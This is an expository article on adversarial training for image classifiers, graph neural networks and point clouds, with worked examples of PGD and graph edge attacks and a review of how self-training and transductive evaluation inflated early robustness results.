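# Adversarial training on graphs and point clouds, and whether defences built for images transfer

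## How adversarial training works on images, and what graphs and point clouds change

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model less likely to fail when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each example, within a set limit, to raise the current model's loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered example. Researchers developed the method on images, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count it among the most effective defences for image classifiers.

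Much of the data people want to classify comes in forms other than images. A social network or a set of papers that cite one another is a graph, which consists of nodes joined by edges. A laser scanner on a car produces a point cloud, an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. Attackers can fool models for both kinds of data, and researchers have tried to defend those models with methods borrowed from images. Whether a borrowed method works depends on how much it relies on properties that only images have, so the image case comes first.

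### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, by an amount a person would barely notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Undefended models have almost no resistance to such inputs. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, a network with standard training correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 0.0% of attacked ones (its robust accuracy). The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

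That limit is the attacker's budget. A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows and which parts of the input they can change. Here the attacker knows everything about the network and can change every pixel. In papers, the budget appears as an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 8/255.

The formulation that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote training as a contest between two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other:

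$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss, $\delta$ the alteration, and $S$ the set of all alterations within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed alteration that most increases the model's loss on this image. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If $S$ contains only the zero alteration, the formula describes ordinary training.

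This formulation is appealing because a low loss under the worst allowed change to an image would guarantee that no allowed change to that image can fool the model. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. Trainers instead use a good approximation, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD).

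### One step of PGD

PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a single update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten such steps of 2/255 within the budget of 8/255. The following example shows one step with those settings, using made-up gradients for three pixel values partway through an attack.

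| | Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 120 | 127 | +0.030 | 129 | 128 |
| Pixel B | 60 | 57 | −0.002 | 55 | 55 |
| Pixel C | 251 | 254 | +0.010 | 256 | 255 |

The step takes pixel A nine levels from its original value, one more than the budget permits, so the projection pulls it back to 128. Pixel B moves the full two levels, although its gradient is one-fifteenth the size of A's, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. Pixel C is well inside its budget but stops at 255, the maximum pixel value, because the projection that Huang and colleagues describe also keeps values in the valid range. To a first approximation, the step raises the loss by 0.030 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 + 0.010 × 1 = 0.044. The attack then computes new gradients at the new values and steps again.

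The evidence that ten steps of PGD can approximate the worst case is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they granted that isolated points of higher loss might exist. Training with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that needs less computation, had already proved inadequate because slightly more elaborate attacks still found points of high loss. However, using PGD slows training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

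### The image yardstick

The first CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way reached 46% robust accuracy in their own tests. The RobustBench leaderboard lists it at 44.04%, measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. In April 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard was the largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that model first.

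In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a somewhat higher result than any on the leaderboard. Their vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard has no entry for their model. Other records may exist, but 74 to 75% is a fair yardstick for transfer. The best known defence still fails for about a quarter of attacked images on one of the easiest datasets in the field. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Wu and colleagues' best model reaches 44.07% robust accuracy with the same budget.

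Data explains a large part of the rise from 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues kept the training method fixed and varied the mix of real and generated images. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% with nine parts generated to one part real. Adversarial training on a single citation network lacks this extra data, so a disappointing result there need not mean that the min-max idea has failed.

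Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones and found that their clean accuracy averaged 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 7.59 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. This is a fairer estimate of how much the training itself reduces accuracy, though more than half of those matches are approximate. Most recent work replaces the plain loss with TRADES, which makes the trade-off adjustable through a weight $\beta$ that sets how strongly to penalise differences between predictions on the clean and attacked images. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta$ at 3. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without clean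 accuracy, for images and other data alike.

The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images is probably below 100%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, some images of horses no longer looked like horses. Their extrapolation from many training runs also levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their record model.

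### Adaptive attacks

A score from a standard battery of attacks can flatter a defence that the battery does not suit. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which someone designs with full knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, shows the difference. It adds an operation to a finished robust network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' top model, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench then records a second evaluation, in which the attack used a substitute gradient for the added operation, and the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the addition. (Bunzel's comparison still gives the 75.28%.)

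Larger drops appear further down the table. A defence that placed a differential-equation layer on top of an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluators added examples crafted against the underlying network. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes substantial resources. Graph and point-cloud defences have not been evaluated as thoroughly, so an early success there deserves more suspicion than one on CIFAR-10.

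### Graphs and graph neural networks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, represent a graph with $N$ nodes as two tables of numbers. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers for each node. In Cora, a common test graph, the nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. The usual task, node classification, is to predict the labels of some nodes (here, the papers' topics) given the labels of the others.

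A graph neural network (GNN) does this by message passing. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result. After two layers, information has travelled two edges. The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling, whose layers have the form

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde{A}\,H^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\big)$$

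The rows of $H^{(k)}$ are the nodes' representations after $k$ layers, starting with $H^{(0)} = X$. $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from each node to itself, rescaled so that nodes with many neighbours do not have too much influence.

A single false edge can substantially change a node's output. Consider a simplified layer that averages a node's feature with those of its neighbours. If the node has the feature 0.2 and its two neighbours have 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.3. An attacker who links the node to another with the feature 1.9 raises the average to 0.7 without altering any features. If the node had 27 neighbours and the same starting average, the same edge would raise it only to about 0.36, so nodes with few neighbours are easier to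 attack. Jin and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade a scoring system.

Attackers can make structure perturbations to a graph, which add or remove edges, or feature perturbations, which change the numbers attached to nodes. They can also inject new nodes. The budget usually limits the number of changed entries, either across the whole graph (global) or for each node (local). Altering a target node's neighbours may be enough to attack it without changing the node itself.

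Evasion attacks alter the input after training, when the model's parameters are fixed, while poisoning attacks alter the data before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data. All the image results above concern evasion. Evasion and poisoning are less distinct on graphs, because learning there can be transductive or inductive, a distinction that image researchers rarely need. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the training graph, with their features and edges visible and only their labels hidden, whereas in inductive learning they are new at test time. A transductive model therefore trains on clean versions of the same nodes that an evasion attack later alters, which may make a defence look better than it is.

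### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud is a list of $(x, y, z)$ coordinates, often about a thousand points sampled from the surface of an object, and the usual task is to identify the object. Unlike the arrangement of pixels in an image, the order of the list carries no meaning, so shuffling it doesn't change the object.

PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2017, deals with this by treating every point alike and then merging the results in a way that ignores order:

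$$f(\{p_1, \dots, p_n\}) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i}\, h(p_i)\Big)$$

The same small network $h$ turns each point $p_i$ into a long vector of features. Taking the maximum of each feature across all the points gives one vector for the whole object, which a second network $\gamma$ classifies. A symmetric pooling operation is any merging operation that does not depend on the order of the points, such as a maximum, a sum or an average.

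If three points have features (0.1, 0.9), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5), max pooling gives (0.7, 0.9). The third point supplies neither maximum, so an attacker could delete it without changing the output. Deleting the first point would lower the second pooled feature from 0.9 to 0.5. Gradients also reach only the points that supply a maximum, which affects what adversarial training can learn from.

### Five assumptions of the image recipe

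Jin and colleagues name three obstacles that set graphs apart from images: the structure is discrete, the nodes are not independent, and it is hard to judge whether a change is noticeable. Point clouds raise further problems, so five assumptions behind adversarial training on images may not hold for these kinds of data.

1. Inputs vary continuously. PGD moves a pixel by two levels and measures the effect, but an edge is either present or absent, and two-hundredths of a citation does not exist. A point can slide smoothly through space, though adding or deleting one is again all or nothing.

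2. A small norm ball (the set of inputs within the budget) preserves the true label. This fails for perhaps a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and there a person can at least look. On a graph, a few new edges may really change the class to which a sparsely connected node belongs, and in a point cloud a modest shift may erase the thin handle that separates a cup from a vase.

3. Training and test examples are separate. Two photographs do not influence each other's classification, whereas nodes in one graph do, and in the transductive setting the test nodes sit inside the training data. Point clouds mostly keep this assumption, since each object is an example of its own.

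4. Inputs lie on a fixed, ordered grid. The budget for an image compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the original. Points have no such positions, and once an attacker adds or removes some, plain subtraction of one cloud from another no longer works. Nodes have no natural order either, and their neighbourhoods differ in size, so one change weighs more on some nodes than on others.

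5. One kind of change covers the main threat. For images this was always partly a convention, since an attacker could also rotate a picture or paste a sticker on the object. On graphs the choice between edges, features and injected nodes is unavoidable, and point clouds can have points moved, added or removed, or turn as a whole. Training against one kind of change may leave the others open.

The first of these is also a matter of scale. A graph of 2,708 nodes, the size of Cora, has 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 possible undirected edges. Cora contains a little over 5,000, so almost all the changes an attacker could make to its structure would add citations. If an attacker can change only one edge, a defender could in principle try all 3,665,278 possibilities, but two changes allow about 6.7 trillion combinations.

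## The first training against edge changes, and why its gains misled

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGD to edges by letting them take fractional values during the attack. They then used the attack for what they described as the first optimisation-based adversarial training of GNNs. This training seemed to recover more than half of the accuracy that an attacker could remove, but a 2023 reanalysis attributed most of the recovery to another part of the training procedure, which partly reveals the test nodes' labels.

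### An attack on fractional edges

The attack assigns a switch to every pair of nodes. A switch at 1 flips the pair, which adds an edge where there was none and removes one where there was. A switch at 0 leaves the pair alone. If the matrix $S$ holds the switches, the altered graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S$$

where $C$ has $+1$ for each pair without an edge and $-1$ for each pair with one, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Cora needs 3,665,278 switches, one for each possible edge, and a budget of $\epsilon$ changes means that the switches may sum to at most $\epsilon$.

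Xu and colleagues let each switch take any value from 0 to 1. If a missing edge has its switch at 0.3, the model receives an edge of weight 0.3, and the neighbour's features enter the message-passing sum at roughly three-tenths of their usual strength. The GCN formula accepts such weights without modification. The loss therefore has a gradient for every switch, including those of edges that do not exist, and PGD can follow it:

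$$s^{(t)} = \Pi\big(s^{(t-1)} + \eta_t \nabla_s L(s^{(t-1)})\big)$$

Here $s$ lists all the switches, $\eta_t$ is a step size that shrinks as the attack proceeds, and $\Pi$ projects back into the budget. The image version uses only the sign of each gradient, but this one also uses the gradient's size, so the switches for the most damaging flips increase fastest.

The projection differs more from the image version, where each pixel has its own limit and can be projected separately. Switches share one budget, so the projection has to adjust their scores together. It first clips every score to the range from 0 to 1 and checks the sum. If the sum exceeds the budget, it goes back to the unclipped scores, subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from all of them and clips again, with $\mu$ chosen so that the new sum equals the budget.

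Suppose three switches have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 after a gradient step, and the budget is one change. The scores sum to 2.0, which is 1.0 too much, so each score drops by 1/3, to about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. If the last score were 0.2 instead, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would push it below zero. Clipping would stop it at 0, and the other two would each have to drop by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4. With millions of switches, nobody knows in advance which scores will reach zero, so the program finds the amount to subtract, $\mu$, by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it.

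An attacker must either flip an edge or leave it alone, so the last stage turns fractions such as 0.57 into a real graph. It treats each switch as the probability of a flip, draws 20 random graphs, discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the one on which the model makes the most mistakes. With the three scores above, about 26% of draws flip nothing, 50% flip exactly one edge and 24% exceed the budget.

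Fractional edges make the search possible, but a gradient measured at a fraction may not match the effect of flipping a whole edge. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, list this mismatch and poor scalability as the biggest weaknesses of PGD on edges. *EvA* (2025), which replaces gradients with an evolutionary search, gives examples in which flipping edges together has a different effect from flipping them one at a time, and its search found more damaging changes than a gradient attack did. Xu and colleagues showed that their attack's loss settles over 200 iterations. That is weaker evidence than the 100,000 random restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on images, because a search can settle on a poor solution.

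Xu and colleagues alternated 20 attack steps with one update of the model's weights. They repeated this 1,000 times, compared with 200 updates for an ordinary GCN, and doubled the number of hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the model more capacity. The training algorithm as published omits the random draws, so it fits the weights to graphs with fractional edges, which no real attacker could produce. The attack makes the draws only when it has to produce a finished graph for testing.

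### The gains on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on Cora and Citeseer, another citation network. They trained the model with labels for 140 of Cora's 2,708 nodes and 120 of Citeseer's 3,327, and measured accuracy on 1,000 test nodes, averaged over five random splits. The attacker could make edge changes equal to 5% of the number of existing edges, or 271 on Cora and 236 on Citeseer.

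PGD was a stronger attack than its predecessors. It cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.8% to 72.0%. A greedy attack with the same budget lowered it to 74.8%, and a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them lowered it only to 81.1%.

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 72.0% to 78.0% on Cora and from 64.0% to 67.8% on Citeseer, without lowering clean accuracy on either graph. Robust image models lose several points of clean accuracy, so gains of this size without such a loss should have raised some suspicion. The table below shows accuracies for larger budgets on Cora, calculated from the error rates that Xu and colleagues reported.

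| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 15% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| 5% of edges | 72.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 75.2% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| 15% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| 20% | 59.8% | 59.9% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

Protection is best when the attacker changes the same share of edges that the model was trained against, and it drops quickly when the two differ. A model trained for 5% is only 0.6 points better than an undefended one when the attacker changes 10%. A model trained for 20% gains 1.4 points against a 5% attack and loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommended training at 10% as a compromise, but a defender who misjudges the attacker's budget gets a much smaller gain than the headline figure.

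The next year, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced a version that needed less computation in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*. Their greedy attack uses whole edges instead of fractions. It computes the gradient, flips the most promising pairs in a batch and repeats until it reaches the limit on edge changes. It could handle Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 nodes, on which the older attack would need about 194 million switches and was not feasible.

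On Cora the greedy attack was weaker than PGD and left an ordinary GCN at 74.2% accuracy, but training against it worked about as well. The resulting model had 77.3% accuracy under the PGD attack, compared with 78.0% for the model trained on PGD itself, a difference well within the variation between splits. The 2020 paper presents this as a gain in efficiency. In hindsight, it also suggested that the choice of training attack mattered little, perhaps because most of the benefit came from something the two methods shared.

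### Self-training did most of the work

Both methods used predicted labels as well as real ones. In *GCN ADV Train*, the instructions for their published code, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tell users to train an ordinary model first, because robust training requires its predictions. They don't mention this step in their paper's section on robust training.

The technique is called self-training, and it is much older than graph defences. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a label for every other node. A second model then starts from scratch and learns from all the nodes, treating those predictions (pseudo-labels) as if they were real. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the combination with adversarial training as

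$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde G \in B(G)} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \Big\}$$

$G$ is the clean graph, $\tilde G$ an altered one and $B(G)$ the set of graphs within the budget. The first sum covers the $m$ labelled nodes. The second covers the rest, and its targets are the predictions of the first model $f_{\theta'}$ on the clean graph. On Cora the first sum has 140 terms and the second has 2,568, including every test node. An ordinary GCN classifies about 82% of test nodes correctly, so the second model trains on mostly correct labels for the test nodes, which the first model predicted before any attack.

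To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with each method alone, and with both. The attacker in training could change 10% of edges. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy, and adding adversarial training raised it only slightly. Adversarial training alone could leave the model less robust than normal training did. The pattern held for other GNN architectures, for a 5% limit on edge changes in training, and for Citeseer.

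Gosch and colleagues called the harm from adversarial training alone surprising. A likely cause is that the attack concentrates its budget on a few nodes, though their experiments do not isolate this. Without pseudo-labels, the training loss counts only the 140 labelled nodes, so the attack can make all its changes around them. A budget of ten per cent of Cora's edges allows about 540 changes, or nearly four for each labelled node, and the average node has only four neighbours. The model would then learn from neighbourhoods that barely resemble real ones. With pseudo-labels, the loss counts all 2,708 nodes, so the attack has to spread the same 540 changes across them.

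Mujkanovic and colleagues also attribute the gains to self-training, but this is not independent confirmation because the two papers share two authors. Others have since distinguished self-training from adversarial training. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses them as separate baselines and notes that a larger set of labelled nodes usually makes either one more robust by improving generalisation. The benefit of self-training therefore does not come only from leaked test answers, and Gosch and colleagues still found a benefit when the test nodes were absent from training. But the 2019 result does not show how much of the gain would remain on new nodes.

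### A model that memorises the graph

Gosch and colleagues also showed that the transductive setting would have been a poor test of robustness even without pseudo-labels. They described a deliberately useless defence that adds a memory of the clean training graph to any trained GNN. Whenever the model receives a graph to classify, it substitutes the stored one, so the attacker's changes never reach the GNN, however many edges are added or deleted.

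Their Proposition 1 states that this modified model is perfectly robust when the test nodes are already in the training graph. Whether or not the graph is attacked, it makes the same predictions as the original model does on the clean graph, so its clean accuracy does not change and its robust accuracy is the same. With this modification, the ordinary GCN of 2019, which has 81.8% clean accuracy on Cora, would also have 81.8% robust accuracy at any attack budget. That is higher than the 78.0% from adversarial training, although the model has learned nothing about resisting attacks.

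Proposition 2 also shows that memorising is an optimal solution to the min-max problem. An attacker can always choose to change nothing, so a model's error under attack is at least as high as its error on the clean graph. No model's error under attack can therefore be lower than the lowest clean error that any model achieves. A memorising version of the model with the lowest clean error reaches that limit, so a training method that fully solved the min-max problem could still produce a model that only looks up memorised answers.

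An image classifier that stored the clean test photographs could use the same trick, by matching each attacked photograph to the closest stored one. Researchers prevent this by withholding test images until training is over, but they cannot do so in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are part of the training graph. In the inductive setting the trick fails, because the model has no stored record of a node that did not exist during training.

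A defender whose graph never changes does have the clean copy and may as well use it. But then an attack after training is not much of a threat, since the defender can ignore any altered version. Gosch and colleagues argue that such attacks matter mainly where the data can also change for legitimate reasons. A model that has memorised the clean graph would miss a paper's genuine new citations along with the false ones.

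Nobody had reported perfect robustness from adversarial training until Gosch and colleagues produced it in practice. They used GPRGNN, a GNN that first processes each node's own features and then mixes in information from nodes up to ten steps away, with a learned weight for each distance. If training sets every weight to zero except the one for distance zero, the model ignores the edges. A GCN can't do this because its formula always mixes in the neighbours.

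They trained GPRGNN with pseudo-labels against an attacker whose budget was 100% of the edges, so it could make as many changes as the graph had edges to begin with. They then tested the model with several attacks at the same enormous budget:

| Test graph | No attack | PGD, 100% budget | Most damaging attack, 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
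| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.0% |

In each case, the most damaging attack greedily flipped one edge at a time. A GCN with the same training lost accuracy rapidly as the attacks grew.

When an attacker can rewire nearly everything, a model does best to ignore the edges, and GPRGNN could do so. It came to behave like a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses only a node's own features. MLPs have "infinite robustness against structure perturbations", as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts it, because they never use the edges. Ignoring the edges would normally reduce accuracy, since citations carry a lot of information about a paper's topic. Here it reduced accuracy by almost nothing because the pseudo-labels already contained that information. The first model had used the clean edges to predict a label for each test node,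 and GPRGNN only had to memorise which features went with which label.

This is why Gosch and colleagues call the solution trivial. It is another form of the memorising model of Proposition 1, but it stores the answers in the network's weights instead of keeping a copy of the graph. For a new paper, the model would have no memorised answer and could use only the words in that paper.

Other studies shared the flaw in Xu and colleagues' work. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which evaluated it transductively. Only the 2019 and 2020 papers trained directly on the worst-case edge changes, as the min-max formula prescribes. *EvA* repeats the warning about a false sense of robustness and treats inductive tests as the main ones. Gosch and colleagues still found that adversarial training was an effective defence when test nodes were held out and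 the model was flexible, such as GPRGNN, so they criticise the evidence from 2019 more than the method.

### When the training graph is already poisoned

Adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from, because it trains the model to give correct answers throughout a region of allowed changes around the training graph. If an attacker has already altered that graph, the region is centred on the altered version instead of the clean one.

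Mujkanovic and colleagues explain in an appendix why they left adversarial training out of their audit of seven graph defences. They write that if the graph is already poisoned, training would enforce robustness around the attacker's version and might even reinforce the attack. They do not test this possibility.

Self-training could cause this. Suppose a poisoner links an unlabelled biology paper to several physics papers before training, so the first model gives it the pseudo-label "physics". Adversarial training then uses "physics" as the correct label and trains the second model to predict it under every change within the budget, including the removal of the false links. The second model would learn to keep predicting the attacker's label even after someone had repaired the graph.

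In Xu and colleagues' formulation, the trainer moves first in evasion and the attacker moves first in poisoning. They proved that, with the same loss and budget, a trainer who plays optimally never does worse by moving second, but their experiments did not show this advantage. Under an attack designed for retraining, a retrained GCN had 69.2% accuracy on Cora, compared with 72.0% for a fixed one under PGD. They cautioned that the retrained weights may not have been optimal. The proof also assumes that the trainer can optimise over every node the attacker wants misclassified, whereas a real trainer lacks most of those labels.

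Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that evasion is mainly of interest for inductive learning and poisoning for transductive learning. The 2019 experiment, however, combined a transductive graph with evasion. Poisoning is the more natural threat to such a graph, but it leaves adversarial training without a clean graph to work from. Jin and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020, when they assigned adversarial training to evasion and left poisoning to methods that try to clean the graph.

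Testing adversarial training against an adaptive poisoner would also take a lot of computation. The poisoner has to work out how each change to the graph would affect the trained model by tracing gradients back through the whole training run. With the 2019 settings, one run contains 20,000 attack steps, and the poisoner would have to trace through all of them for each step of their own search. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite this computation as another reason for leaving the method out.

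Later work on poisoning has used self-training and adversarial training separately. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* splits the training data into partitions, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions. It uses self-training to make up for the very few labels in each partition. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses an attacker who corrupts the labels of some training nodes but doesn't change the edges. It combines adversarial training with a step that tries to detect the corrupted labels, and describes adversarial training against this threat as still largely unexplored on graphs.

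## Training graph networks that can adjust their message passing

When Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from the training graph, adversarial training still did little for a GCN. They attributed this to the GCN's design, which barely allows it to change how much each node relies on its neighbours. They therefore used networks that can learn this reliance, and wrote a new attack that limits the changes around each node. On the citation network Citeseer, the best of these models kept 70.1% accuracy under an attack that cut an ordinary GCN to 45.3%. However, adversarial training produced only about a quarter of that difference, and on the largest graph it added about one percentage point at best.

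### Fixed and learnable filters

A GCN layer mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, in proportions that depend only on how many neighbours the nodes have. Training adjusts what the network does with the mixture but not the proportions. If an attacker adds a false citation, training can't reduce the false neighbour's share of the mixture.

Gosch and colleagues compare networks by writing their message passing as a weighted sum of powers of the normalised adjacency matrix:

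$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \tilde{A}^k H$$

Here an MLP computes the initial class scores $H$ from each node's own features. The rescaled adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$ is the one from the GCN formula. Multiplying by it once mixes in the scores of direct neighbours, and multiplying $k$ times mixes in scores from up to $k$ steps away. The weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much the result of $k$ rounds of mixing counts in the final scores $Z$. The weights $\gamma_k$ together define the network's graph filter.

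An MLP puts all its weight on $k = 0$, and a GCN layer puts all of it on $k = 1$. APPNP spreads information over ten steps with fixed weights, which under the settings in these experiments are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, with the remaining 0.35 on the tenth step. GPRGNN has the same form, but it starts with random weights and learns them together with the MLP. ChebNetII also learns its filter, but it builds the sum from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers.

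In the earlier example, an attacker added one edge and raised a node's neighbourhood average from 0.3 to 0.7. The node's own feature was 0.2. A network that gives weight 0.8 to the node's own feature and 0.2 to the average outputs 0.22 before the attack and 0.30 after it, so the false edge moves the output by 0.08 instead of 0.4. The drawback is that genuine citations also count for less.

Adversarial training can find such weights because an attack makes new changes to the graph in every round. If false edges push the one-step scores towards the wrong classes, a smaller $\gamma_1$ gives a lower loss, so gradient descent reduces $\gamma_1$. The attack then searches for the edges that most harm the new filter's predictions.

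### An attack that works in blocks

The PGD attack of Xu and colleagues needs a switch for every pair of nodes. For arXiv, a citation network of about 170,000 papers, that means more than 14 billion switches, and Gosch and colleagues write that training this way would take several terabytes of memory. They used a cheaper attack from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), a paper with which they share three authors. Its name is projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), and each round has four steps:

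1. Draw a random block of node pairs and hold every other switch at zero. The block had 3 million pairs on arXiv and 500,000 on the other graphs.
2. Take a gradient step on the switches in the block.
3. Project them back into the global budget, by the same bisection as in the older attack.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest switches, and replace the rest of the block (at least half of it) with new random pairs.

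After the last round, the attack treats the remaining fractions as probabilities and draws whole edges from them, as before. For testing, the attack ran for 400 rounds and then 100 more without new pairs. During adversarial training, it ran for only 20 rounds per update.

PR-BCD also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a margin loss. *EvA* explains that with cross-entropy, an attacker can waste much of the budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because lowering the probability of the correct class still raises the loss. The margin loss levels off once a node is misclassified, so the gradient points towards nodes that the attack can still flip.

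### A budget for each node

A global budget lets the attacker concentrate changes on a few nodes. On Cora-ML, a citation network similar to Cora, Gosch and colleagues calculate that a budget of 5% of edges allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 edges. The 798 seems to count each edge once in each direction, because a graph of 2,810 nodes with that average has only about 7,980 distinct edges, which would allow 399 changes. That would still be enough to rewire the whole neighbourhoods of many nodes, most of which have fewer than three edges. When they ran PR-BCD against a GCN on this graph, it often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. Changes of that size may also alter the node's true class.

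Their own attack, locally constrained PR-BCD (LR-BCD), therefore also limits the changes at each node to half its number of edges, rounded down. The attacker can make one change at a node with three edges and none at a node with one edge, although they can still affect that node through its neighbour. The arXiv version sets the limit at a quarter instead. They concede that they have no general method for choosing the limit, and leave the choice to people who know the application.

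The extra limits make the exact projection very hard to compute, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It sorts the switches from highest to lowest and accepts each one only if the global budget and the budgets of both nodes have enough left. Suppose an attacker may make two changes in total, papers A to E each allow one change, and a gradient step has produced the scores below.

| Possible false citation | Score | After PR-BCD projection | After LR-BCD projection |
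|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A–C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D–E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

PR-BCD clips the scores to 1. The clipped scores sum to 2.6, so it subtracts 0.4 from each original score to bring the total to 2. It then draws whole edges, and the most likely outcome, with a probability of 64%, is A–B and A–C. LR-BCD accepts A–B first, which uses up the budgets of A and B. It therefore skips A–C and accepts D–E, which is still within budget. Its second false citation is in a different part of the graph, whereas PR-BCD's most likely outcome adds both to the same paper.

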